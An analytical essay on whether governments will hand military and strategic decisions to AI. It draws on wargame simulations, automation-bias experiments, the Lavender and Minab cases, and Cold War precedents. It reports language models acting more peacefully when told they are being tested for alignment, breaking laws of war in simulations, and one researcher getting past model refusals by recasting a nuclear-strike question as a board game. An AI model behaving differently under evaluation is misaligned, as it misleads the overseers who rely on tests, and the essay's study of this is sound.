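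Law gives at least a partial standard, because some decisions are unlawful whatever a government wants. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 and counted attacks on civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. All three models broke this rule, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on. These models are old, but newer ones could take the same test, and a lower number is better regardless of what counts as good strategy.

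Simulations also leave out real stakes. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew that they and their families might die, and Payne suggests that this fear helped to restrain them in 1962. Human players in wargames face no real danger either, so this weakness isn't unique to tests of AI. But a model may treat a game and a request for real advice as different tasks. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a board game. The launch rates therefore measure how models play a game, and a model that launches in a game might refuse to recommend a launch in a real crisis.

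Simulations are good at revealing weaknesses. If a model's advice changes when someone repeats the question, that is a problem whatever the right answer is. A good result is less informative, because a real crisis will differ from all the simulated ones.

### What buyers can find out beforehand

An AI system's readiness to escalate gives governments a reason not to delegate to it, but only if they can detect that readiness before they rely on the system. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) suggests that detecting it is harder than it sounds. Twenty models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, played a leader deciding whether to start a war. The prompts described the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as high or low, and the models rated their willingness to attack from 0 to 100.

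Half of the time, Chupilkin added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score went down. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, while civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 with it, mainly because success and public support had become less influential.

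A ministry that tells a model it is running a safety test may therefore get more peaceful advice than its officials will get in a crisis. In the delegation game, a state that expects less harm from accidents will delegate at a lower level of suspicion of its rival, so a test that makes the model look safer than it is would make delegation more likely. Buyers can reduce this problem by repeating each question many times, not mentioning a test, and using the same instructions and documents that officials will use.

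Some people expect competition to push AI up the chain of command. DASH shows that AI offers tactical benefits, but the crisis simulations show no comparable gain in the quality of strategic decisions. Leaders may still copy what wins, and GPT-5.2 started winning in Payne's game when it started using nuclear weapons. A government that believed real crises worked like the game might want an AI adviser that escalates readily.

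The results also fit the tactical-first claim, though partly because tactical plans are much easier to score. The models didn't have to choose a country's aims in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that people must decide what outcomes are worth. Governments that want to keep strategic decisions for themselves can cite the models' unstable answers as a good reason. That reason will weaken if developers make the answers consistent, but consistent answers could still be wrong. In Jensen and colleagues' study, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

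## Whether human approval keeps a decision human

Armed forces that worry about an AI's judgement usually promise that a person will have to approve its recommendations. Approval protects against bad recommendations only if that person can tell which ones are bad. If they can't, AI could end up making decisions at higher levels of command without any government choosing this, even though an officer approves each decision.

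### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose an officer receives 300 recommended targets in a ten-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. A glance at the system's summary takes half a minute, and a careful check, including the original images and reports, takes 15 minutes. The officer glances at every recommendation and spends the remaining time carefully checking a random sample. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, these invented figures give the following results.

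| Recommendations per shift | Average time for each | Careful checks | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones that get only a glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 minutes | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 300 | 2 minutes | 31 | 15 | 13 |
| 600 | 1 minute | 20 | 30 | 29 |
| 1,200 | 30 seconds | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Going from 300 recommendations to 600 doubles the wrong ones and cuts the number of careful checks by about a third. An experienced officer would do better by choosing suspicious cases to check, but at 1,200 recommendations there is no time to check any.

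An approving officer learns little from a glance at the summary, because the same system produced both the summary and the recommendation. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, writes that armed forces will rarely pair a system with someone expert enough to audit its output. He compares the approving officer to a shop cashier who told Hawkins's mother that a paperback cost more than a thousand dollars, because that was the price on the screen.

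The officer also can't review what the software leaves out. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, describes a targeting system that would reduce 10,000 potential targets to a list of 1,000 priorities and more than halve the time from information to decision. The command says human judgement will remain "the ultimate authority". But a commander who approves the list has judged at most 1,000 targets. If the software wrongly dropped 1% of the other 9,000, 90 targets that belonged on the list would be missing, though no person rejected them.

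Fear of blame gives the officer another reason to agree. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time, an officer with two minutes is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right in about five cases out of six. An officer who kept overruling it would usually be wrong and would have to explain each mistake to a superior. Deferring is therefore sensible, but an officer who always defers adds nothing. If a careful check made the officer right 99% of the time, the officer would be right in about five disagreements out of six. Human approval is therefore valuable here only when the officer has the time and information to check.

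### What overloaded officers might do

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College predict how people will behave when AI recommendations come too fast. The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they hide the chocolates they can't wrap in their mouths, clothes and hats. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and tells a colleague to run the belt faster.

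Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise in three ways:

- They may bundle decisions, for instance by approving every launcher in a district at once instead of each strike. This puts the human on the loop rather than in it, whatever the rules say.
- They may accept recommendations without the scrutiny that procedures require.
- They may change the system's settings without permission, for example to have it handle more cases by itself or show less detail about each one.

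All three empty the queue, so senior commanders may conclude that their staff can handle more. Hill and Gerras fear that errors will build up unseen and then spread quickly, as in Perrow's tightly coupled systems. They also cite research in which people saw job applicants as less human if they believed an algorithm had selected the applicants. If the same is true of targets, officers may take less care over a person selected by software.

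Hill and Gerras conclude that keeping people in charge of each decision will probably not work in high-intensity war, and that machines able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They support this with an analogy and some psychology, but they did not test officers under this kind of pressure. Their conclusion also depends on nobody being able to slow the pace of decisions. A ship's crew can't slow down incoming missiles, but a headquarters attacking fixed buildings can often strike fewer of them or assign more people to check the targets.

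### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

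People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. In the study's statistical model, they changed their answers after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. But the result suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors.

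In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
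| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The comparison group's practice scores were barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for those scores. They think the cadets' training in AI and in high-stakes decisions may explain it, though they can't prove this.

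They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably misleading. It would make excessive distrust much more common than automation bias. However, it covers 516 of the cadets' trials, close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include many cadets who kept a correct answer because the AI agreed with it.

Rejecting good advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under stress.

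If the officer with 300 recommendations followed wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did, only about one of the 15 wrong recommendations would get through. At the comparison group's rate, about three would. Real results would probably be worse, because the cadets gave their own answers before they saw the advice, whereas an officer approving targets usually sees the machine's answer first. The cadets also identified only ten aircraft, too few to grow tired or complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate software could therefore make people worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

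### What officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed more senior officers, at the Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Nine features varied at random between descriptions, including the technology's precision and autonomy, the number of civilian deaths and who regulated the technology.

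Officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also put more trust in systems that kept some human control, that collected intelligence instead of carrying out strikes, and that were regulated internationally. Lushenko sees this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

However, a survey of trust can't show how carefully an officer will check the two-hundredth recommendation of a shift. Lushenko presents the study as being about strategic decisions, but the officers rated military technology that the Army was using in a war and weren't asked whether a president should accept an AI's advice to start one. Lushenko expects the same considerations to influence trust at the tactical, operational and strategic levels, and cites research on senior British officers that suggests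 the same. If he is right, officers may bring habits of trust from targeting software to strategic advice, where they have far fewer chances to find out whether that trust is justified.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Israel's Lavender system, which recommends people as targets, is the best-known case where human approval allegedly became a formality. Hill and Gerras quote an intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said that however many targets they dealt with, 36,000 more were waiting.

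One person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 36,000 targets in 200 hours, or twenty ten-hour shifts. If each target took an hour to check, ten people working the same shifts every day would need almost a year. Software can produce a list that long, but commanders choose how many people check it and how soon they have to finish.

The account is disputed. In a response that the *Guardian* published in April 2024, the Israeli military described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants. Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports that decisions took seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

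These accounts are partly compatible. Commanders could have set the confidence level themselves while their officers spent only seconds on each name. In that case, people decided how much error to accept, and the software largely determined who went on the list. Establishing whether and how often this happened would require records that Israel has not released.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, at least 123 of them children, and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

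Most of what is publicly known about AI's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials blamed poor intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and excessive reliance on AI. Some headlines left out the other factors. The headline of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) names only AI, and that of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI. The text of both articles describes AI as one of several contributing factors.

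Bloomberg reported that the Maven system recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). The retired American general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a human makes the final decision, but he said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

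Petraeus and the investigators could both be right, because a person may have approved the strike while relying on a system that had ranked an old target file without checking whether the building was still military. The public does not know how long that person had to decide, whether the screen showed the age of the images, or whether a quick check would have revealed the school. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

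It is also unclear whether a staff without AI would have avoided the mistake. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts working with outdated maps mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency. AI could have made such an error more likely in Minab by increasing the number of targets each person had to check, but the pace of the campaign would also have been a cause.

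Witnesses at a hearing in Washington in September told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). A second AI check helps if it draws on different evidence, because two systems that rely on the same old images can make the same mistake. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection when it promotes its targeting software.

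### Decisions to go to war

Overload is much less likely to turn approval into a formality when a head of government is deciding whether to start a war. The leader does not have 300 decisions to make that day, the choice may take weeks, and ministers, generals, diplomats and legislators can all challenge it.

A minister who spends a week on a two-page summary that staff prepared with software still can't see what the software left out. Having many advisers helps only if they have different sources. If five advisers each have a 20% chance of believing a false warning, and their errors are independent, all five will believe it about once in 3,000 cases. But if all five rely on one AI summary that is wrong 5% of the time, and can't check it, they will all be misled once in 20 cases.

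*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), the introduction to a collection of articles on AI and decisions to go to war, describes two ways AI could affect such decisions. One is automated self-defence, such as underwater drones that respond to each other or software that retaliates against a cyberattack. These systems might start a war before any leader had a chance to approve it. The other is decision support, which would leave leaders the final say but might replace some of their human advisers.

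Erskine and Miller think AI will inevitably contribute more directly to decisions about going to war, and soon. They note that intelligence agencies already use it to collect and analyse information, and that companies have reportedly tested systems that predict attacks. They worry most that leaders will mistake a language model's fluent answers for reasoned, truth-seeking judgement, and defer to it or let it take responsibility in their place. They say current models only imitate such judgement, but a model that reasoned well would give leaders an even stronger reason to defer to it.

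Fear of blame could lead a leader either to accept an AI system's advice or to question it. A president who rejected a warning that turned out to be right would look reckless, while one who followed bad advice might say that anyone would have trusted the system. But Lushenko expects political and military leaders to be held accountable for a failed war based on a machine's recommendations, and possibly to lose their jobs. If so, they have a personal reason to question the advice, which an officer approving routine strikes may not have.

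Leaders also have less opportunity than officers to learn when an AI is unreliable, because comparable crises are rare. And they must make some strategic decisions very quickly. In the fictional US-China war that Price and colleagues describe, Chinese leaders had five minutes to accept their system's advice to strike first.

Some scholars expect machines to take over strategic decisions before lethal tactical ones, which contradicts the tactical-first claim. In the US Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, by Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, one speaker says machine decisions are "much more likely at the strategic level" than in choices about whether to kill. This prediction is most plausible for the analysis behind a strategic decision, because software can take over that analysis gradually. None of the experiments above tested whether leaders with days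 to debate would defer to a machine on whether to go to war.

### Keeping the review real

Many officers and researchers think armed forces can keep human approval from becoming a formality. The lower error rate among the West Point cadets is some evidence that training helps. In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, written for a NATO-linked air power centre, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) tell commanders that they need to understand what AI can do and where its limits are. CSET recommends appointing an officer in each unit to teach others about AI and record its errors, much as units already report other accidents. Such records would help commanders learn when to doubt a system, but only if somebody discovers the errors.

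Software design also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best designs make users verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Officers could also record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, as in the aircraft experiments. This would take too long for 300 targets a day, but it would add almost no time to a cabinet's decision about war.

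Commanders can also test whether a review works. Airport security agencies insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could similarly put 20 recommendations it knows are wrong into its officers' queue and remove them before anyone carries out a strike. If the officers caught only two, their approval would provide little protection, even if the rules required it.

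For strategic decisions, a government could have a second team work from the original reports without using the AI or seeing its conclusions. Ten analysts working for a week would cost very little compared with a war. The team would need direct access to the leader, because a dissenting paper is useless if the main staff's software reduces it to one line in a summary. This kind of review is most practical when decisions are few and slow, so governments are more likely to keep real control over whether to go to war than over each strike in it.

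Training and better screens may not be enough if the organisation rewards speed. RUSI's *Trust in AI* argues that the hardest and perhaps most important changes are to institutions, including command structures, culture and leadership. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if official procedures call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are responsible for the resulting errors, even if every officer who approves its recommendations is well trained.

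## How strongly rivalry rewards delegation at the top

Delegation to AI will spread from tactical to strategic command only if rivalry rewards it there too. The reward is probably smaller at the strategic level than in a tactical engagement, but leaders who fear their rivals may delegate anyway.

### Rare wars and useful delays

The nuclear arms race supports Payne's point that old habits survive in strategy because crises are rare and unlike one another. The United States and the Soviet Union were intense rivals that had the same weapons and spied on each other constantly, but four decades of competition did not make the two governments think about nuclear war in the same way. Payne sees no sign that Soviet planners copied the game theory that many American strategists used. The Americans gave a leading role to bombers and later to submarines, while the Soviet Union concentrated on land-based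 missiles, partly because it had a vast interior to put them in.

The rarity of crises and wars weakens the pressure to replace slow human decisions, but it also makes it easier to adopt a dangerous system by mistake, because its flaws can go unnoticed. Suppose an AI adviser handles 99 crises out of 100 well and causes a nuclear war in the other one. A state that relied on it would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten crises without a nuclear war. Its leaders would probably then conclude that the system was safe, and rivals might copy it.

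Strategic decisions often gain from delay. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. After almost a week of secret discussion, he chose a blockade. The Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons, so a machine that decided in a second would have worked from the same incomplete information. A slower decision also gives the other side time to reconsider. Kennedy could wait because the Soviet Union did not know he had found the missiles, but leaders will not always have that advantage.

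A single strategic error, such as starting a nuclear war by mistake, can also be fatal. That should make leaders want a second opinion more than a faster decision, unless they think waiting could be fatal too.

### Fear of a rival's machines

Cyber conflict is a useful test of the pressure on senior decision-makers, because much of the tactical work is already automated. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by other scholars, including that it moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. Lohn expects AI to do little for tasks that are already quick, such as scanning a network, but to speed up slower tactical work, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing patches. The next step is then delayed while people and bureaucracies decide, for instance, whether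 disrupting an enemy's power grid is worth the risk of retaliation. As in the strike-cycle calculation, faster tactical work leaves senior decision-makers as the bottleneck.

Lohn thinks delegation would shorten these delays but doubts that even superhuman machines could remove them. The people with a stake in an operation may want different things, and they may not have said what they want, so a person or machine would still have to find out.

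He nevertheless describes a strong incentive to delegate. In his view, the pace of higher-level decisions depends mainly on how brazen an organisation is and how willing it is to delegate. Fear of a rival's AI may therefore do more to bring AI into those decisions than real improvements in AI. A RAND paper on AI and nuclear war similarly tells planners to consider capabilities that rivals are thought to have, "whether they exist or not". Fear alone could also lead both states in the delegation game to delegate. But Lohn calls his assessments preliminary, and he supports the one about higher-level decisions with reasoning, not with cases of organisations that delegated out of fear.

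CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an experiment on how people react to a rival's AI. In 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the government of a fictional nuclear state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a rival nuclear power. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups, telling one how capable the rival's AI was and the other only that the rival had AI. The rival's moves were scripted, and escalated from a crisis to conventional strikes on the players' state and its ally.

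Knowing about the rival's AI made no statistically significant difference to how players handled the initial crisis or rated the risk of nuclear war. Both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and players looked for ways to slow events down. After the widespread strikes, however, the group that did not know chose a more aggressive conventional response. This suggests that uncertainty about AI matters more once a war is under way.

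With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, such as 30% of one group and 80% of the other choosing the same option. Players chose between responses such as sanctions and strikes, not between human and machine decision-makers. CSIS's result therefore casts some doubt on the idea that a rival's AI makes leaders reckless in a crisis, but the experiment did not test Lohn's prediction that fear would lead them to delegate.

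### Timetables and launch on warning

Competition led governments to restrict their own choices long before modern AI, through plans, procedures and early computers.

| Precedent | What leaders handed over | Pressure | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation timetables, 1914 | Much of the choice of where and when to attack | The army that assembled first expected an advantage | Rulers still had to order mobilisation |
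| Launch on warning, Cold War | Most of the time for judging whether an attack was real | Enemy missiles might destroy their own on the ground | Leaders still had to order a launch |
| Perimeter, 1980s | Part of the decision to retaliate | A strike on Moscow might kill the leadership | Conditions for activation, and probably a human crew |
| VRYAN, from 1979 | Part of the judgement of whether the enemy might attack | Fear of falling behind the United States | No known link to military plans |

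In 1914, the German army planned to defeat France quickly, before Russia was ready, so even a war that began with Russia required an attack in the west. Its staff had scheduled about 11,000 trains for the plan. On 1 August, a misleading report from London suggested that France might stay out of the war, and Kaiser Wilhelm II told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east instead. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a change. The head of the army's railway section later argued that the change would have been possible.

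The Kaiser formally held the decision, but he could not judge who was right and depended on a plan he could not assess. Advice can become delegation in this way. The timetables still left leaders some choice. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled Russia's general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July, then gave in to his generals and foreign minister the next day. Historians still disagree about how far the timetables caused the war, since several governments were willing to risk war for other reasons.

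Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. By 1983, new radars and satellites gave Soviet leaders about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. Late that year, the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Their range was about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from there. But Soviet planners believed it was 2,500 kilometres and calculated that the missiles could reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning, which increased the pressure on them.

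Soviet leaders still kept the launch decision for themselves. Probably no more than three people could authorise a launch, and the missiles needed codes that only they could release. If time was very short, the General Secretary could decide alone. Competition cut the time for human judgement to a few minutes, but it did not lead the government to give the decision to a machine.

A calculation shows why a government might want a person there even for those few minutes. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but also raises a serious false alarm once every two years. In peacetime, the chance of a real attack might be 1 in 1,000 each year, so only about one alarm in 500 would be real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 10% in a single week, and the same alarm would be about 91% likely to be real.

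The sensors give the same reading for a real attack and a false alarm, so the correct response depends on a political judgement about how likely the enemy is to attack. Petrov had to make that judgement when the word "Launch" appeared on his screen at a time when US-Soviet relations were unusually bad (World Economic Forum, 2018).

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand", because it feared that an American surprise attack might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Klare describes a semi-automatic system that would launch missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and all communications from Moscow had gone silent. In a more detailed account from former Soviet officers, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If both conditions were then met, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker,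 who could launch rockets that broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

By their account, the machine would determine whether the leaders had lost control, but people would still decide whether to fire. That determination is a large part of a strategic decision, so Perimeter, which entered service in about 1985, is the clearest exception to the tactical-first claim. It had some of the features that make tactical decisions suitable for machines. Its sensors had narrow tasks, the response was ready in advance, and the enemy might have destroyed the communications. But its designers went ahead even though nobody could test the system in a real nuclear war and an error could have killed millions of people, which are two of the strongest reasons for keeping machines out of strategy.

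The American economist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would retaliate automatically. Johnson (2023) explains in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that such a device makes a threat more credible, because a leader whose country has already been destroyed gains nothing by striking back and might decide not to. The enemy would have less reason to test whether that leader would retaliate. However, a secret device cannot deter anyone, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

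Perimeter's more likely advantage was that it let leaders wait. If they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they did not have to launch on a doubtful warning. Automation could then reduce the pressure to decide hastily, although people who argue that rivalry drives automation usually assume the opposite.

The United States dealt with the same danger by delegating to another person. From 1961 to 1990, it kept an aircraft in the air around the clock with a general on board who could take command of the nuclear forces if the headquarters below were destroyed. Rivalry did not force it to build a system like Perimeter, but this is only weak evidence that leaders can resist a rival's example, because Americans learned about Perimeter after the Cold War had ended.

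The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have since proposed an automated system for the United States. They argued that new weapons might leave too little time for the existing command system, and suggested an AI with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect an attack and direct the response. Klare writes that hypersonic missiles could cut the time for assessing an attack from as much as 30 minutes to as little as five. Johnson nevertheless reports a consensus among the nuclear powers that the risk of accidental war is too great to justify automating retaliation, and current nuclear agreements are consistent with that.

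### The KGB's computer model

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer model called VRYAN to measure the balance of power with the United States. The KGB advised the Politburo, the country's top leadership, that the balance had become too complicated to assess accurately without such a model. VRYAN went into use in 1979, a year before Phalanx, the best-known automatic naval gun. It contributed to strategic analysis, but that alone doesn't mean Soviet leaders delegated decisions to it.

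The model contained about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. It scored Soviet power against a fixed American value of 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, preferred 70, and regarded 40 as a critical threshold. By 1984, the Soviet score had fallen to 45. According to one intelligence report, the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of falling below 40, but there is no evidence that the Politburo had such a plan or that the model was connected to military operations.

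VRYAN's results depended on its designers' assumptions. They reportedly based the data on factors that had decided the Second World War, which were a poor guide to how a nuclear power would behave. KGB analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it became clearly superior, so a decline in Soviet economic strength looked like a growing danger of war. CSIS suggests that an AI trained on past crises would tend to treat war as unlikely, because few crises lead to one. VRYAN shows that this depends on how the model is designed. If its designers assume that the enemy is aggressive, more data may only make their fears look scientific.

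The KGB also collected warning signs through agents abroad, in an operation called RYaN. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes a catalogue of 292 indicators, some of which involved watching the White House car park. Officers had to report alarming signs even if they did not believe them. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

In 1984, a senior KGB officer worried about misleading indicators, and the East German spy chief Markus Wolf insisted on continually checking whether events really amounted to a crisis. Even so, the monthly reports continued until April 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over. The system was never tested by a war, and no rival punished the Soviet Union for keeping it.

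It is uncertain how much all this influenced Soviet leaders. In 1984, American intelligence estimates dismissed their talk of war as propaganda, but *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, found that important Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a surprise attack, and that VRYAN was supposed to warn them when Soviet weakness might justify striking first. In her review for War on the Rocks, Salisbury thinks the model's conclusions probably did not bring the world to the brink of nuclear war. The board and Salisbury could both be right if the leaders were already afraid and the model made their fear look objective. Almost all the leaders had trained as engineers, so they may have found a precise number especially persuasive.

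### What happened in financial markets

Trading firms are a good example of competition leading organisations to use machines they don't understand. The investment company Man Group at first held back an AI system because its engineers could not explain the trades it made. Price and colleagues recount that the firm began using it widely after tests showed consistent profits, even though no one could yet explain all its decisions. Man Group later used AI to help manage more than $12 billion, and other firms followed.

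Accidents did not reverse the trend, because no firm had a reason to give up its algorithms while its rivals kept theirs. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points and regained much of the loss within the hour. Price and colleagues blame the fall on trading algorithms and a London trader who had placed deceptive orders. In February 2018, the index fell 700 points in 20 minutes.

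Competition harms slow adopters of AI much sooner in markets than in war. A firm that keeps human traders may lose customers within a year, but a state may keep human leaders for decades before this does it any harm.

The damage from an error is also easier to contain in a market. In 2012, faulty software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in less than an hour. It soon had to sell itself to a competitor, but other firms carried on trading. In the 2010 crash, a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators made automated trading safer without banning it by introducing automatic pauses for individual shares. Two states at war have no exchange that can stop them both or cancel a missile strike. The automatic delays that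 Price and colleagues propose would require rivals to trust each other to observe them.

The analogy is also weaker evidence about the top of an organisation than it appears. Man Group delegated trades, which are frequent and easy to score, but its managers still decided when to isolate the system and how much money to give it. If war followed the same pattern, commanders would delegate many engagements, but governments would still decide whether to fight.

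### Autonomy as a signal in RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) was an early attempt to see how people would use AI and autonomous systems in a confrontation. Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues ran a wargame of a conventional crisis and conflict in which human players could set their systems to different degrees of autonomy.

They used those settings to show resolve and commitment. This gives leaders a reason to delegate besides making better decisions. A government that lets its drones fire automatically signals to its rival that the next provocation will bring a response, whether or not anyone wants one by then. Schelling's black box works the same way. Rivals competing to show resolve may delegate even where speed matters little.

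The machines' speed led to inadvertent escalation in the game. RAND concluded that machines would probably also be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. That makes automation a risky way to show resolve, because the machines might miss the concession that the threat was meant to produce. The players' experience suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, so governments could have safer ways to show resolve.

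All the players were human, and the settings they changed governed weapons, not national policy. The game therefore shows how tactical delegation could widen a war, but not if leaders would let a machine decide whether to fight one. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games at the operational and strategic levels. Six years later, a War on the Rocks article still described a need to "move beyond anecdote" and called for games designed like scientific experiments and run often enough to measure how reliable the results are.
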